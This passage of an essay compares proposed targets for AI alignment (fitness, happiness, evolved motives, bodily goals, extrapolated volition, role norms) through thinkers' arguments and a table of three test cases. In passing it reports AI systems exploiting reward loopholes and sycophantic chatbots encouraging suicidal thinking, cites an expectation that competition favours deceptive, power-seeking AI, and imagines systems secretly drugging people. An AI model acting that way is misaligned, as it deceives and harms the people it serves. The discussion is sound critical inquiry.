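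Dearnaley could reply that he would consult people's evolved future selves only about values that are badly maladaptive and have no easy fix, and that he wants a discussion rather than an order. But if "maladaptive" means bad for fitness, contraception is an obvious candidate. If it means bad for things people care about, such as staying alive, then asking what people would want if they were "more evolved" adds nothing to asking what they would want "if they knew more".

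### Tribalism and dominance

Another commenter objected that evolved values conflict, and that copying them into an AI system wouldn't make it safe. People want power and high rank, and a system with the same ambitions could be very dangerous. People also favour their own group. The commenter thought that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, and that anyone who derives values from evolutionary psychology is likely to end up with tribalism.

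Dearnaley answers the first point by arguing that an AI system should serve people's motives without sharing them. A good system would defend everyone's right not to be killed without claiming that right for itself. This deals with the system's own ambitions, but the system would still have to decide whether to help a man who wants to dominate his neighbours. Dearnaley proposes counting only the values that the great majority share and staying silent on the rest. The commenter doubted that this would leave enough values to base decisions on, since people are often split about evenly on political questions.

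Counting only shared values also doesn't remove the ugly ones. Envy and favouring one's own group are about as widespread as parental love. Dearnaley accepts that tribalism made sense on the savanna, but argues that in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe. That seems wise, but it comes from reflecting on the modern world rather than from the tribal motive itself, which a victory over a neighbouring country would satisfy just as well.

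Dearnaley also argues that people shouldn't give moral weight to AI systems that truly want only to serve them, because moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. He presents this as practical advice for people who don't want humanity to die out. A commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters to him whatever evolution implies, and that he could still take precautions against a dangerous system, for example by storing it safely until people knew how to treat it well. This is a general difficulty with the proposal, because people may care about something else even if Dearnaley is right about what moral concern evolved for.

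### What a body seems to want

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that AI researchers pay too much attention to brains. In a 2022 essay, he argued that the rest of the body has evolved goals of its own, which people can't report because they don't know about them. Bodies regulate blood sugar, fight cancers before anyone notices them, and carry pregnancies through changes the mother cannot feel. Miller calculates that if organs could vote by weight, the brain would get about 2% of the vote.

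In one of his examples, an anorexic girl tells her AI assistant that she is fat and shouldn't eat today, while her heart rate and blood chemistry show that she could soon die. A system that followed only her stated preferences would help her starve. In another, a jujitsu student tells a robot sparring partner to attack as hard as it can. She doesn't mean it literally, and she couldn't say how much pressure her elbow can take before it breaks. The robot needs information about her body that her instructions don't contain.

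These examples show that AI systems need to know a lot about bodies, but they don't show that a body's goals should override the person's. The student wants an unbroken elbow, even if she can't describe its limits. The anorexic girl is a harder case, but the life she would probably be glad to have after recovering can explain why the assistant should help her eat.

The two explanations have different implications for a kidney transplant. The patient's immune system will attack and destroy the donated kidney unless she takes drugs to suppress it. Her body is doing what it evolved to do, yet no doctor would weigh her immune system's interests against hers. Miller gives cases in which the brain should perhaps take priority over the body, such as a dying patient who has signed a refusal of further treatment, or a firefighter who risks his life for strangers. He suggests that the person or the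 family might want the AI system to favor the brain in such cases, which would mean that people's wishes determine when bodily goals count.

Miller also comes closer than most writers to proposing fitness as a target. He notes that, from an evolutionary point of view, the body exists to carry eggs and sperm, and he wonders whether AI systems should serve the genes in those cells instead of the short-lived brains that evolved to help spread them. He leaves the suggestion for another essay. It would do badly under his own method of counting votes by weight, because ovaries and testes weigh much less than a brain.

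### Many values and no single score

Heylighen gives a different reason why a single target may fail. He takes the idea of *vicarious selectors*, which do some of natural selection's work in advance, from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that is likely to be poisonous before the poison can kill it. Evolution kept adding such selectors. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal with more foresight can see a thorn bush, imagine the pain and walk around it. In humans, feelings, beliefs and social norms also act as selectors.

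Heylighen stresses that this system doesn't combine everything into one score. Each selector responds to its own part of the situation, and different selectors dominate at different times. A hungry man eats without restraint, then remembers after dinner that he wants to lose weight. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as useful because each selector keeps the others from going to extremes. If the man hears a twig crack behind him, fear can override both hunger and dieting at once.

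If he is right, any single formula for human values would leave something out, as King Midas's wish did. Universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish already have this problem.

Heylighen calls evolved values proxies for fitness, but that doesn't make fitness the real goal. A count of papers is a mere proxy for good research because people care about the research itself, but most parents don't care about gene frequencies.

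Heylighen also uses his account to dismiss fears that AI will harm humanity. He argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, because they never had to compete for food or mates. He adds that they absorb ordinary human values from their training texts, which makes it very unlikely that one would suggest making paperclips out of people. And he thinks no machine could pursue a single goal ruthlessly, because there are too many possibilities to check. Even a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences.

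Heylighen's chess example counts against his argument. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, yet they beat every human player while optimising only for winning. A system can do damage without finding the best possible plan. Hendrycks also expects competition among AI systems to favour some that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody intends it. Heylighen accepts that systems exploit loopholes in their rewards, and that training chatbots to please has led some of them to encourage people in paranoid or suicidal thinking. His reassurance about AI is much less convincing than his account of why human values are so varied.

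### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's own answer to the problem of smileys was *coherent extrapolated volition*, a 2004 proposal that avoids writing down a list of values. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that most of them ended up sharing.

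He illustrated the idea with a man who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help should give him box B, because he asked for A only to get the diamond. Most cases are harder because people's deeper wishes are less clear. A woman who asks for a cigarette also wants to be healthy, and she may or may not want somebody to remind her of it.

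Under extrapolated volition, people could keep parental love and give up tribalism if they chose to after learning where both came from. Dearnaley's definition starts by including both motives.

Dearnaley mainly objects that nobody knows whether the process would settle on an answer. People might keep changing their minds as long as they continued reflecting, or reach different conclusions depending on which facts they considered first. He adds that Yudkowsky reportedly thought the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Cruel wishes might also survive the process, a weakness Gabriel found in other reflective standards.

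### Norms for a job

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether AI systems should serve preferences at all. They begin with a common way of learning preferences from behaviour, which assumes that people are more likely to choose options they expect to be better. The probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is how good the person expects the option to be, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the best one. If *β* is 1 and she values a doughnut one unit more than an apple, she will choose the doughnut over the apple about 73% of the time.

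A system can run this calculation backwards. If a woman chooses doughnuts on 73 days out of 100, it will infer that she values them more than the alternative. But she may be trying to give them up and failing on most days. The model would then treat her lapses as her preference and her successes as noise. Researchers can add known human weaknesses to the model, but they may miss some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a proof that even favouring simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that the woman is trying to get as little of what she wants as possible.

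They argue that preferences are a poor foundation in any case, because people construct them from reasons and values and change them from one setting to another. An AI system should instead follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should try to be a good assistant, much as a pharmacist follows the standards of pharmacy without a theory of what humanity wants. Different systems could follow different standards, so people with very different values could still agree on how each system should behave.

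This is attractive because people often agree on how a pharmacist should treat customers while disagreeing about the good life. But agreement depends on who takes part. Until 1965, Connecticut banned even married couples from using contraceptives, so an AI pharmacist that followed the law in 1960 would have had to turn such couples away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that couples who wanted contraceptives had a stake and had never agreed to the ban. That is a good answer, but it means existing norms aren't enough and somebody has to judge which norms people could reasonably accept.

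### Sugar, contraception and a contentment drug

Three cases show how the targets differ. In the first, a man with diabetes craves sweets, and a drug could reduce his appetite. In the second, a couple want to have sex without having a baby. In the third, a new drug would make everyone permanently content without damaging their health or their ability to think.

| Target | Craving for sugar | Contraception | Contentment drug |
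|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Recommend the appetite drug if he can still have children or help relatives | Discourage it, unless spacing births leads to more descendants | Oppose it if contented people would have fewer children |
| Lifelong happiness | Recommend the appetite drug if he will feel better overall | Provide it if the couple will be happier | Give it to everyone |
| Immediate approval | Give whichever answer pleases him today | Provide it | Praise whatever each person has decided, then give it to anyone who will be pleased |
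| Evolved motives | No clear answer, because he craves sugar and also wants to live | Provide it for the sake of sex and closeness, unless they also long for a baby | Oppose it as a substitute for love, achievement and the rest |
| Bodily goals | Divided, because his heart would benefit but his body resists losing fat | Divided, because it blocks reproduction but avoids the strain of pregnancy | No objection |
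| Extrapolated volition | Recommend the appetite drug if he would want it after careful thought | Provide it if their choice would survive careful thought | Probably no shared answer |
| Norms for the AI's role | Explain the benefits and side effects, and let him decide | Give accurate advice in confidence | Let informed adults choose, and never give it secretly |

The sugar case hardly separates fitness from wellbeing, because a man who stays healthy will usually feel better and be more use to his family. Many people already pay for drugs that reduce their appetite, so they evidently don't want to satisfy every evolved craving. A man who knows that sugar is damaging his eyes has a good reason to take the drug, even if he has never heard of natural selection.

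Contraception can serve people's wellbeing and evolved motives without serving their fitness. Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes a man and a woman who meet in a bar, go to a hotel and use a condom. The evening does nothing for their fitness, but they would be astonished if an AI system tried to correct that. Few couples would probably thank a system that secretly replaced their contraceptive pills with sugar pills, even though the swap might increase their fitness.

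In the third case, happiness differs from the other targets. Much depends on whether taking the drug is voluntary. Hindriks and Douven's experiment with pills suggests that many people might accept contentment if somebody offered it. But a system whose only goal was happiness would have no reason to let people refuse. It would put the drug in the water supply, and a woman whose son had just died would feel fine at his funeral. Most people would probably reject that, for much the same reasons they reject the experience machine.

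Nobody would complain after taking a drug that made them happy, and someone who thinks only happiness matters can cite this in its defence. The same would be true of a drug that made everyone long for as many descendants as possible. People who had taken it would be glad they had and sorry for those who had not. If approval after a change were enough to justify it, an AI system could justify either drug, and the choice between happiness and fitness would depend on which drug it gave people first.

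Extrapolated volition and the norms of a role usually lead to the same action in these cases, but they differ when people choose something they would reject after more thought. Suppose the diabetic man refuses the appetite drug because of a rumour about side effects, and would accept it if he knew the facts. A system that followed his extrapolated wishes might slip it into his food, while one that followed medical norms would tell him the facts and then accept his refusal. Most people would prefer the second system as their doctor. Defenders of extrapolated volition can reply that a better-informed version of the man would also object to secret medication. They may be right, but his doctor can only ask him what he wants now and has no way to check that prediction.
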